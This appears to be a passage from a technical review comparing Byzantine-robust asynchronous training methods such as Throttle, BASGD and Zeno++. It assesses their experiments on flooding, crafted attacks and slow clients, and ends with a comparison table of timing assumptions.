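Otsuka and colleagues trained an image classifier on MNIST with five hostile clients. The main text gives 25 clients in total, but the appendix describes 20. In the flooding tests, the hostile clients sent random vectors at increasing speed, until they supplied 94% of all updates. In some tests they sent the same vector every time, which resembles replay, although the vector was never a genuine update.

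Flooding severely damaged several of the other methods, while Throttle kept a higher accuracy overall. Throttle did better than Dahan and Levy's method with a weighted geometric median, as expected once more than half of the updates are hostile. It also beat BASGDm when the hostile clients repeated a fixed vector, which is harder to explain because the five hostile clients could spoil at most five of the 11 buffers.

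These results are good evidence that Throttle can survive crude flooding. They are weaker evidence that the shrinking weights help, because Throttle also cut each repeated vector from length 10 to length 1, and the tests don't separate the two effects. A random vector is also a fairly mild attack, since in a model with 66,230 parameters it is usually almost perpendicular to the true gradient.

Throttle did much worse when attackers carefully chose what they sent. Under the Fall of Empires attack, its accuracy was 59.6% or 61.5%, depending on q, compared with 96.0% for BASGDm and 94.0% for Dahan and Levy's method. All three reached about 99% without an attack. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum and tuning the length limit would narrow the gap, but they leave this to future work.

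In a separate test, forty honest clients solved a least-squares problem, and one of them slept for 100 times its computing time after every gradient. This had little effect on Throttle's progress per gradient, although training became less stable with q = 1.5. However, the slow client still supplied 1.7% of the gradients, only about a third less than an equal share of 2.5%, so the test provides little evidence about a client that never reports.

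Without the slow client, Throttle's final error was about 19 times smaller than ordinary asynchronous SGD's with q = 1.1, and about 54 times smaller with q = 1.5. The paper's text still calls q = 1.1 the best setting. Results for q = 1.1 varied so much between runs that the apparent advantage of q = 1.5 may be due to chance.

### How the methods compare

Otsuka and colleagues' overview of asynchronous robust methods includes nothing newer than Dahan and Levy's work, and it leaves out AsyncFilter. The experiments in all four papers used ordinary gradients or momentum on small models, so they don't show how these methods would handle DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients.

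| Method | Assumption about timing | Effect of flooding | Effect of delay or withholding | Timing attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno++ | The validation gradient is at most k versions old | Hostile gradients can pass when the validation gradient is short | Late work may fail the test, and missing sites go unnoticed | None |
| BASGD | Hostile and very late workers together number at most r | Each hostile worker spoils only one buffer | Holding one buffer's workers slows or stalls the run | None |
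| Dahan and Levy's weighted rule | Under half of updates are hostile, and each worker's delays vary by at most a factor of K | The hostile workers' weight grows with every update | Slowing honest workers raises the hostile share | None |
| Throttle | Every client reports in every round | One client's weight is at most 1/n + 1/(q − 1) per round | One missing client can stop progress | Flooding |
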